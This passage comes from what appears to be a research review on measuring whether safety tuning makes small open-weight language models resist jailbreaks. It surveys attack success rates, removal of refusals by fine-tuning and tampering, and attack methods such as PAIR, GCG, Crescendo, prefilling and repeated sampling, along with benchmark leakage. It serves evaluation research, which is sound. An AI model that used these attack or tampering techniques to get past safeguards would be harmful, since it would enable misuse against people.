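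They compared the method with refusal training, which used the same harmful prompts and final answers but no reasoning, and with deliberative alignment, which taught the model to reason about safety on every prompt. The table gives ASR in percent on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, and on malicious requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

| Model and test | Original | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
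|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WildJailbreak | 42.8 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, WildChat | 32.2 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WildJailbreak | 46.7 | 18.5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WildChat | 29.2 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildJailbreak | 32.5 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WildChat | 40.3 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 8.4 |

EASE had an advantage on WildJailbreak because the 1,500 disguised prompts in its second stage came from the training half of the same collection. On WildChat, which is a fairer test, EASE and deliberative alignment performed almost equally well on the two Qwen models, while EASE did much better on Llama. EASE's clearer benefit is speed. On ordinary common-sense questions, the smaller Qwen model's answers averaged 31 tokens with EASE and 317 with deliberative alignment.

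Adaptive attacks also became less effective. PAIR's success rate on AdvBench requests fell from 36–42% before the training to at most 2% afterwards. Scores for knowledge, common sense and mathematics hardly changed, but Shi and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the trained models may over-refuse. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training answers and judged the results, which may make the trained models look somewhat safer than they are, as it may in the Egida study.

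None of these methods used preference pairs. Both stages of EASE are SFT, as is the refusal training that Shi and colleagues compare it with. They use UltraFeedback, but only for ordinary prompts with one answer each. They describe DPO as one of the methods that produce shallow safety, citing earlier work, but they don't include a model trained with DPO on safety pairs. EASE is evidence that safety reasoning helps small models more than bare refusals do, but it can't show whether preference tuning would do better or worse with the same prompts.

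### The reply from safety preference tuning

Supporters of safety preference tuning can accept all the survey's numbers and still reject the broader conclusion, because the MiniCPM and Danube models learned from pairs that rewarded helpfulness. Their results don't show what happens when the preferred answer to a harmful request is always the safe one. Hu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, and average ASR fell from 11.3% after SFT to 1.0% after DPO.

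Wang and colleagues still list DPO among the ways to make a model safer. They advise developers to include enough safety examples in the preference data and to retest the model after each stage of training.

The survey's finding still matters despite this reply, because people who download a small model get whatever preference tuning its developer chose. The developers of MiniCPM, Danube, SmolLM2 and BitNet all relied mainly on general data. A developer could also do careful safety work during SFT and then lose some of the resulting safety in a later DPO stage that is meant to improve conversation and includes no safety pairs.

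Tuning on safety pairs might also show little benefit on the weakest models. Crescendo already failed in 69 of 70 attempts against MobiLlama 0.5B, so tuning could not lower its ASR much further.

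## The case that prompt tests are the wrong test for open weights

Prompt tests measure how often a prompt gets a harmful answer from a model as its developer released it. Some researchers think this rate is of little use for judging an open-weight model, whether tuning raises or lowers it, because anyone with the weights can train or edit the refusals away and then ask for anything in plain words. Doing so is now quick and common. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under a search term for copies that no longer refuse.

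A jailbreak that works on one request may fail on the next, so an attacker has to keep trying. Refusals only have to be removed once, and whoever removes them can share the altered copy with everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that safety preference tuning cuts a small model's ASR from 45% to 5%, and that a copy with its refusals removed answers 85% of harmful requests whether or not the original had that tuning. The tuning then makes the original model harder to jailbreak, but it makes no difference to anyone using the altered copy.

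In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) accept that the refusal rates developers report are useful, but point out that they describe only the released version of a model. The alternative is to measure what the model can do without its refusals and how hard they are to remove.

### What a model can do without refusals

Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, and their study informed the company's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025. They tested the 120-billion-parameter version, which is much larger than a small model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" risk threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second is whether the release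 would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

To answer them, the researchers took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

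On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, which would count as a complete success on a refusal test. After the harmful fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

On cybersecurity tasks, by contrast, the released model never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and specialised training improved its scores only slightly. In exercises on simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The models were limited by their skill, which a refusal rate doesn't measure either.

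OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in either field. On all but one of the internal biology tests, it scored below o3, an OpenAI model that was also below the High threshold. On the remaining test, it beat o3 by a point. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

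Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which makes the company's conclusion that the advance was small somewhat more credible. A more serious problem is that no one can prove that a search for the worst case has found it. The researchers also warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still make open models dangerously capable.

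Thinking Machines Lab asked a similar question before it released Inkling in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, outside tests by four organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst the model could do. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

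Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports refusal scores of 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, another safety benchmark. According to the card, role-play and indirect wording sometimes get past the refusals. The company released Inkling anyway, because it based the decision mainly on what the model added to the capabilities already available. It also tested versions with their refusals suppressed, but the card gives only the overall conclusion, so readers can't check how close the result was.

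Both companies were assessing large models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares Llama 3 models of different sizes with and without their safeguards. Their effective dangerous capabilities were about the same at every size with safeguards in place, but increased with model size once the safeguards were removed. A prompt test can therefore make a small model and a large one look equally safe even though removing their refusals would have quite different consequences.

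This weakens the case against prompt tests for small models, at least for the most severe harms. If a 1-billion-parameter model can't give useful help with a biological weapon, it matters less that someone can remove its refusals. It could still write threats, scams or hate speech, which need much less knowledge. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

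### Tamper resistance as a quantity

Tamper resistance is the ability of a model's refusals to survive changes to the model. One way to express it is as harmful compliance after the most damaging change that an attacker can afford:

$$T(b) = \max_{a}\; H(M_a), \quad \text{with } \text{cost}(a) \le b \ \text{ and } \ U(M_a) \ge 0.9\,U(M)$$

- $M$ is the released model, and $M_a$ is the same model after a change $a$.
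- $H$ is the average harmfulness of a model's answers to harmful requests.
- $U$ is its score on a test of general ability.
- $b$ is the attacker's budget, for instance a number of training steps.

With a budget of zero, the attacker can't change anything, so $T(0)$ is the released model's score. For a tamper-resistant model, $T(b)$ stays low as $b$ grows. The condition on $U$ excludes changes that ruin the model. For example, if a model scored 45% on the ability test before the attack, it would have to score at least 40.5% afterward for the attack to count.

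Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use this 10% limit in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, including further training on harmful data, training on harmless data and interference with the model's internal activations. They tried 40 configurations of each and kept the most harmful result within the limit. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on that test, and a model that damaged would be of little use to an attacker.

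They graded answers with StrongREJECT's scoring method, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Keeping the highest of several hundred noisy scores probably inflates that figure a little, but scores this high still show that tampering can remove refusals from models of this size.

Ordinary post-training also does not reliably make safeguards harder to remove. The table shows the small models' average harmfulness after malicious tampering, and lower scores mean more resistance.

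| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Post-training seems to have helped the Qwen models and hurt the Llama ones. But after tampering, the base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, and the post-trained ones just gave better harmful answers. Scores were higher with GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, but the contrast between the families was the same.

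Each pair consists of a base model and a finished one, so comparing them can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the other training stages. Running the same test on a small model immediately before and after safety preference tuning would show whether the tuning made its refusals harder to remove.

Defences designed to resist tampering don't hold up well either. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three 8-billion-parameter models, which are larger than the models this report counts as small. On the two chat models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after tampering within 0.04 of the undefended version. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, and average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

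Some defences slow down a weak attacker. The researchers limited one attack to 64 training steps on mostly harmless data. Booster, a defence that tries to reduce the effect of harmful training, then cut the score on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 once they had tuned its settings. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in that experiment still ended at 0.82 or higher. A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless it states how much training the attacker was allowed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

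### Refusals lost by accident

An owner can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and others fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on general instructions with no harmful content, and both gave more harmful answers afterwards. Yoon and colleagues found that harmless preference data can have a similar effect.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on two public instruction sets, five times per set with different random seeds, then sent it the 440 plain requests in SORRY-Bench. Compliance rose substantially in every case. After four passes over one dataset, the Llama model's compliance ranged from 73% to 82% across runs that differed only in their seed.

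The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the base versions. If the researchers used those, the models had few refusals to lose, and the rise in compliance may mostly show that they learned to follow instructions. In another experiment, training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions raised compliance much less. This suggests that compliance rises because of new content or a new style of answer, not because of fine-tuning itself.

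A later study from the same institution, the National Research Council of Canada, started from the chat versions and found a less consistent effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with checkable answers and kept the version that did best on each task, as an owner probably would. They then used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 1,840 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful for their two small models.

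| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.4 | 27.0 |
| After school mathematics | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| After science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| After multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 48.7 |
| After yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 5.2 |

The Llama model became less safe on every task, though only the yes/no questions made much difference. The Qwen model usually became safer. Its jump to 48.7% is probably a measurement error, because training on multiple-choice questions taught the Qwen models to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. The 5.2% may also partly reflect one-word answers.

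Other results on small models are just as mixed. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma 2 2B, though less than harmful training did. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the effects on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters vary with the model and the training language. In one set of runs, Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer plain harmful requests but more adversarial ones, so an owner who checked only plain requests would have thought it had become safer.

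A good score on a prompt test before fine-tuning doesn't show how much of the safety will last. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares two aligned versions of a Llama 3 model that both started with an ASR of 0%. After training on 100 harmless examples, one had an ASR of 85.7% and the other 59.6%.

Accidental loss of refusals is easier to prevent than deliberate removal, because the model's owner wants to keep them. One method, SafeLoRA, computes the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights, then adjusts any fine-tuning change that departs too far from it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that when the Llama model was trained on mathematics, SafeLoRA cut its rate of harmful answers from 11.2% to 5.7% but also lowered its mathematics accuracy from 35.8% to 31.1%. But on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, it lowered accuracy and slightly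 raised the rate of harmful answers.

### People who have only prompts

Defenders of prompt tests can accept that refusals are removable and still care how often a jailbreak works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users won't have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers are a concern. The 8,000 altered copies on Hugging Face show that such models are easy to find, but they don't show how many people use them instead of the originals.

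Many people also use small models through someone else's product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a phone app that passes requests to a server. If safety preference tuning lowers ASR there, the product becomes harder to misuse. Thinking Machines Lab advises developers of such products to add input and output filters instead of relying on Inkling's refusals alone. If they do, the test should cover the model and its filters together.

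Testing such a product with black-box attacks alone would still be too lenient. If it runs a public model unchanged, an outsider who identifies the model can download the same weights, use them to search for a trigger, and type it into the app. Meade and colleagues found that triggers transfer poorly between different models, but this attacker has an identical copy. White-box prompt attacks are therefore relevant even when nobody outside the company can alter the weights it runs.

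Harmful answers can also reach people who aren't attackers. Someone in distress may ask a dangerous question directly, and a teenager may try a jailbreak copied from a forum. Neither is likely to retrain a model first, so the right measure is the share of such requests that get a harmful answer.

### Which test supports which claim

The two sides are mostly defending different claims, and each claim needs its own test.

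| Claim | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| Tuning reduces harmful answers for people who use the model unchanged | ASR before and after tuning, on direct requests and on jailbreaks that those people could use |
| Owners can adapt the model without losing its refusals | The same ASR tests after fine-tuning on several ordinary tasks, with several seeds |
| Refusals are hard for someone with the weights to remove | Harmful compliance after tampering, at a stated budget and with ability preserved |
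| Releasing the weights adds little risk of severe harm | Dangerous capability after removing refusals and training for harm, compared with models already available |

A developer who reports only that safety preference tuning lowered ASR has evidence for the first claim. The strength of that evidence depends on which jailbreaks the developer ran and how hard they tried.

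## Which attacks are run, and how hard they try

The same safety training can make a small model look safer or less safe, depending on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 4B with a version that its developers had trained further for safety, using reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. When a second language model rewrote the requests, the training cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 98% to 75%. When an algorithm used gradients to search for nonsense endings for the requests, ASR rose from 36% to 67%. With fixed templates, ASR hardly changed, going from 86% to 83%.

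A developer could report a 23-point fall in ASR after running only the rewriting attack, or a 31-point rise after running only the gradient search. Every change in ASR is measured under particular attacks with a particular budget, and researchers disagree about which attacks and budgets a claim of greater safety has to cover. Some, like Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, run a broad set of known jailbreaks. Others think a test means little unless the attacker adapts to the tuned model and keeps trying.

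### The public request sets

Most tests start from one of a few public lists of harmful requests. Some of these lists come with attacks and a judge, which makes them complete test suites.

| Set and year | Requests and their source | Attacks included | Judge | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 plain instructions, published with the GCG attack | None | A list of refusal phrases | Many near-duplicates; some requests that a text model can't fulfil |
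| HarmBench (2024) | Requests on many topics, including copyright, with some for models that handle images | A range of automated attacks | A classifier trained for the purpose | Some near-duplicates |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, partly derived from earlier sets | Prompts from published attacks, with support for adaptive ones | A language model that labels answers safe or unsafe | Overlap with the sets it draws on |
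| StrongREJECT (2024) | Plain harmful requests, partly derived from earlier sets | None in the request set | A score for refusal, specificity and convincingness | Overlap with the sets it draws on |
| WildJailbreak (2024) | Disguised requests, in separate training and test parts | The disguises themselves | Varies by study | Developers also train on it |
| MLCommons v1.0 (2026) | 264 plain requests from a public practice set | 12 single-turn attacks, kept secret | Several language models working together | High judge error; no multi-turn attacks |

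AdvBench and JailbreakBench mostly ask for harmful content outright, as *Behind the Mask* (2025) notes. Without an added attack, they only test direct requests.

AdvBench is still widely used despite its faults. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that one of its requests is for a music video and that several dozen amount to asking how to build a bomb. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured how similar the requests are to one another. By a strict standard, more than 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate in the set. By a looser standard, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16% by the looser standard, but the figure for a matching sample of mathematics problems was 3.5%.

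Duplicate requests make a result look more certain than it is. A model that learns to refuse one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse dozens of others, so counting each separately gives far too much weight to one learned behavior.

Studies that draw on the same set can also test different requests from it. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 200 requests from HarmBench, while Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested 159.

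Newer suites have appeared since, partly because fixed collections of jailbreaks date quickly, as *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) warns. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) covers attacks, defences and evaluation methods together. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent suite, from the industry consortium MLCommons. Version 0.5 of that benchmark introduced testing every request with and without an attack, and version 0.7 sorted attacks by how they work.

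To choose requests for version 1.0, the organisers ran a large public practice set on 12 models. They kept requests that at least two models answered unsafely but most answered safely, so that an attack would have some safe behaviour to undo. They then tested eight open-weight models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack, counting 11 of the 12 attacks (the judge couldn't handle the other one). Among the three models in the smaller size class, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. That class includes models of up to 31 billion parameters, so the figure is weak evidence about models under 5 billion.

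MLCommons doesn't publish the attacks, because developers could train on them and improve their scores without making their models more robust. As a result, only authorised reviewers can check whether the attacks suit a given purpose. The plain requests, which make up the other half of the test, come from a public set, so a developer may already have trained on them.

### What each attack varies and what it costs

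*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) notes that researchers usually sort attacks by the access they need, how they search and whether they rely on another language model. Attacks differ greatly in the resources they use and in the reasons they might fail even when the target model isn't robust.

Fixed templates change how a request is presented, for instance by setting it in a story or encoding it. They need only black-box access, and each try requires one answer from the target model. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, running templates against 200 requests took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request.

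A low rate of unsafe answers under templates may mean the model couldn't decode the prompt. In the MLCommons results, role-play and similar templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the model's instructions and small alterations to the text each drew them between 12% and 15% of the time. Maple and colleagues think the low rates for encoding may reflect models that failed to understand the request. A model may also have learned to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains. Three of the large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, and Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which of these explanations applies, or whether the judge misread the answers.

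Rewriting attacks such as PAIR also need only black-box access, but they use a second language model that can change the whole request. Each round requires a call to that model and an answer from the target. In the same tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, this took about as long as running templates. The rewriting model limits how strong the attack can be, so a low score can mean that this model refused to help, or that it softened the request so much that a harmless answer satisfied it.

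Some versions use no second model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, in which the target rewrote the requests and judged its own refusals. This design is poorly suited to a before-and-after test because safety tuning might make the model worse at attacking as well as harder to jailbreak, and either change would lower ASR.

Gradient search needs white-box access. It varies a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to the request, and it takes by far the most compute of these attacks because every step tests many candidate strings on the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, and they stopped after ten steps. The original version of GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries to the target per step. A low score may therefore mean only that the search stopped early. It can also mean that the search got stuck,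 since current gradient attacks are unreliable even with a lot of compute. The 36% and 67% that Ehghaghi and colleagues found for the two Qwen3 models come from ten-step searches, and a full-length search might not show the same gap.

Multi-turn attacks need only a chat window. They approach the harmful request gradually, varying the path of the conversation. Each try takes several replies, and the model has more text to process at each one. A small model may do well simply because it loses track of the conversation, or because the tester used a script. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) distinguishes scripted conversations from those in which the attacker reads each reply before choosing the next message, and describes the second kind as the stronger threat. Leaving out multi-turn attacks can hide a large weakness. Crescendo, for example, still succeeded against the small models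 trained with R2D2.

Repeated sampling is the simplest attack. The attacker sends the same request again, or a slightly altered copy, until a harmful answer appears. It needs only black-box access, and the number of answers sampled measures the attacker's effort. A low attack success rate may just mean that the tester made too few tries, or that the tries weren't really different, for example because the tester had turned off random sampling and got the same answer every time.

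### Old prompts on a new model

A static test sends the same jailbreak prompts to the model before and after tuning, so only the model changes. The comparison is biased in favour of the tuned model when the prompts were found by a search.

A search alters a prompt until it works on one model, so the finished prompt is fitted to that model's weights. Tuning changes those weights, and the old prompt may stop working even though a new search would soon find another. Suppose a search finds working prompts for 60 of 100 requests on the untuned model. After tuning, 20 of those prompts still work, but a new search finds working prompts for 50 requests. Reusing the old prompts would show a 40-point drop in the attack's success rate, while the drop for an attacker who searches again is 10 points.

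Some of that fall could occur without any gain in safety. The search selected prompts that worked on one particular model, so almost any change to that model's weights, even training it on cooking recipes, will make some of them fail.

MLCommons has a rule against testing models that helped to create its attacks, because the resulting prompts would put those models at an unfair disadvantage. The untuned model has the same disadvantage when a developer reuses prompts in a before-and-after test. The organisers accidentally broke the rule once by testing Qwen2.5 7B, which had helped to write the prompts for one attack. They warn that its results may look worse than they should.

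The size of the bias depends on the attack. Meade and colleagues found that nonsense triggers transfer poorly even between closely related models, so reusing them could make safety tuning look much more effective than it is. Zhao and colleagues' GCG figures have this weakness. Ready-made jailbreak templates are probably less affected. When Chang and colleagues gave two copies of one pretrained model the same safety training in a different order, almost the same templates worked on both. Templates that weren't fitted to the untuned model also have no built-in advantage against it.

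In an adaptive test, the attacker should rerun the search and also choose an attack based on how the defence works. For a model tuned to refuse, one obvious choice is prefilling, because Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed the first few words of an answer most. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

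This result shows that a low score against old prompts can be very weak evidence of robustness. It doesn't show that safety preference tuning would do as badly, because those defences used many different techniques. Nasr and colleagues also criticise the common practice of treating a standard attack such as GCG, run unmodified and with a small budget, as a test against a determined attacker.

### When the training data contains the test

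Leakage is overlap between a model's training data and the test, either in the attack templates or in the requests inside them. If training pairs a role-play template with refusals, the model may learn to refuse that template whatever it contains. It may also refuse a request it saw in training, whatever the template, without having learned anything about other requests.

If a dataset contains near-duplicates, a random split can still put copies of test requests in the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest. If a test request has one near-copy, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training data. More than 45% of the requests have at least one near-copy, so over a third of the test requests would have one in the training data ($0.45 \times 0.80 = 0.36$).

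Testing on a different dataset from the one used in training may not help much. Golchin and Wetter list both JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT among the derivatives of AdvBench and HarmBench, so a developer who trains on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench could be testing some of the same requests. It is much safer to hold out whole topics and attack styles, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did for Egida.

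Leakage can also hide a benefit of safety tuning. Many chat models learned from public jailbreak collections during SFT, before any tuning on safety pairs. If the test uses the same collections, ASR is already low before that tuning and has little room to fall. An unchanged ASR on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the tuning did nothing.

### Asking again

A model that refuses a request once may still answer it on another try, as Kapoor and colleagues' reachability estimates suggested. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that testing only one answer per request underestimates a model's vulnerability, because further answers reveal harmful behaviour that the first did not.

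Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests from AdvBench to Llama 2 7B, which is above the small range. A judge that applied StrongREJECT's criteria found no harmful answers when the model answered each request once, but found at least one for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times. Some of these could be judging errors, since every extra answer is another chance for the judge to make one.

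If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose safety preference tuning cuts the success rate per try from 1% to 0.2%. In 100 tries, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to 18%. In 1,000 tries, it falls only from nearly 100% to 86%. After the tuning, the attacker needs about five times as many tries to have an even chance of success, 347 instead of 69.

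Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it works every time, so extra tries lower the measured success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts this rule with one that requires only a single success. An attack that works on 90% of tries is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten, but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding all ten times. The stricter rule helps measure how reliable an attack is, but it badly underestimates the danger from someone who needs only one harmful answer.

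Studies often mix results from attacks with different budgets. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that the field doesn't clearly separate attacks that test one finished prompt from those that count any success among many tries. This difference can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna 7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack beat a fiction template by 32 points when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and the template drew one. With at most five answers each, the template won by 50 points. For the second comparison, they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

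### Whether the tries are independent

The formula holds only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. This can be a fair approximation for a single request, but an ASR covers many requests, and some are much easier to jailbreak than others. Five models are each tested on 100 requests in the invented figures below.

| Success per try | Average per try | ASR, 100 tries | ASR, 1,000 tries |
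|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.2% on every request | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
| 10% on ten requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% on the same ten requests, 0% on the rest | 0.2% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% on two requests, 0% on the rest | 0.2% | 2% | 2% |

In the last two rows, tuning cuts the average success rate per try by four-fifths from the third row, but the two rows differ for an attacker who keeps trying. In one, all ten weak requests stay weak, and the attacker still succeeds on almost as many requests as before. In the other, tuning fixes eight of the ten completely, so those eight fail however many times the attacker tries.

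Feng and colleagues build this variation into their estimates. They assume that tries are independent for any one request, but that the success rate varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large budgets, this leads to

$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx \big(1 - \text{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of tries the tester made, $N$ is the larger number of interest, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the remaining requests give way. If half the requests have fallen after 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 80% will have fallen after 1,000.

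They compared this with a simpler method, which measures each request's success rate over 100 tries and puts it into the simple formula. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the simple method's estimate of ASR at 1,000 tries was off by 12.04 points on average, while theirs was off by 1.66. The simple method's estimate was too low in every combination but one, where both methods were exact. It assumes a success rate of zero for any request that failed in all of the first 100 tries, when the true rate might be one in 500. Both target models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, are outside the range of small open-weight models.

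Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, went up to 10,000 tries and included a small model, Qwen2.5 3B. On this model, $\alpha$ grew with the number of tries, so a curve fitted at small budgets would underestimate the attacker's progress at large ones. Biroli's formula, fitted on at most 100 variations of each request, misjudged the share of requests that the attacks had not yet broken at larger budgets by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 for the method of Feng and colleagues.

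Other researchers had reported that attacks suddenly speed up at very large budgets. Biroli attributes this to small request sets. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request, the hardest one left determines the rest of the curve, and a larger set would delay that point.

Biroli also found that success depends on both the request and the particular variation of it. Because a poor variation may fail every time, a hundred answers to one variation are not equivalent to one answer to each of a hundred variations. The absolute ASRs in this study are unreliable, since human raters agreed with only 14% of the main judge's "harmful" labels on the 3-billion-parameter model. However, the formula also predicted well with stricter judges. Most experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires white-box access. A smaller test that altered letters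 instead gave similar results. The formula doesn't cover attacks that learn from each failure.

It is easy to overlook when repeated tries are not independent at all. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which every stored answer was genuine, but the tries all repeated a single attempt because neither the prompt nor the model varied. It suggests checking for this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. In its main tests, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

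### From one number to a curve

An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually get a harmful answer from any model that has even a tiny chance of giving one. Defenders of safety tuning can fairly object that a test with no limit on attempts fails every model, including one that the tuning has greatly improved.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave the attacker's computing power unrestricted because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a group of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible standard for a developer who claims that a model is secure, but it is much less useful for comparing two checkpoints, because both may have an ASR close to 100%. Even ten steps can be too many for a comparison. Qwen2.5 0.5B had an ASR of 99% under all three attacks in the study by Ehghaghi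 and colleagues, so a test with that many steps could hardly show that another model was worse.

Reporting ASR as a curve over budget answers the objection and still accounts for determined attackers. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the work needed to break it. They plot ASR against average computation per request, which puts templates that need little computation and searches that need a lot on one scale. The table gives two points from their curves for Tülu 3 8B, which is above the size range for small models, before and after its DPO stage. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations.

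| Attack | ASR after ten steps, SFT → DPO | Computation to reach 50% ASR, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 50% → 67% | 52 → 41 |
| Rewriting | 42% → 75% | not reached → 80 |
| Gradient search | 31% → 52% | not reached → 521 |

DPO made all three attacks more successful and cheaper. This agrees with other results for Tülu 3, whose preference data was mostly general.

Curves can also cross, which a single number can't show. Feng and colleagues found that, with one try each, random changes to spelling and capital letters worked less well on GPT-4.1 mini than a model trained to write jailbreak endings. By 15 tries, the random changes worked better. The curves for two checkpoints could cross in the same way, with the tuned model safer against a few tries but no safer against many. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats an attack as a tradeoff between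 sampling more answers and searching for a better prompt, so a curve for one fixed strategy may still underestimate what an attacker could achieve with the same budget.

The relevant number of tries depends on the attacker. At the speeds that Ehghaghi and colleagues report, someone with one graphics processor could make several thousand template tries overnight, and nobody can limit how often people query a model on their own machines. If tuning cuts the success rate per try from 1% to 0.2% on every request, this attacker will still almost certainly succeed by morning. Someone who gives up after ten tries in a phone app would succeed about 10% of the time before the tuning and about 2% of the time after it.

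## What counts as a successful jailbreak

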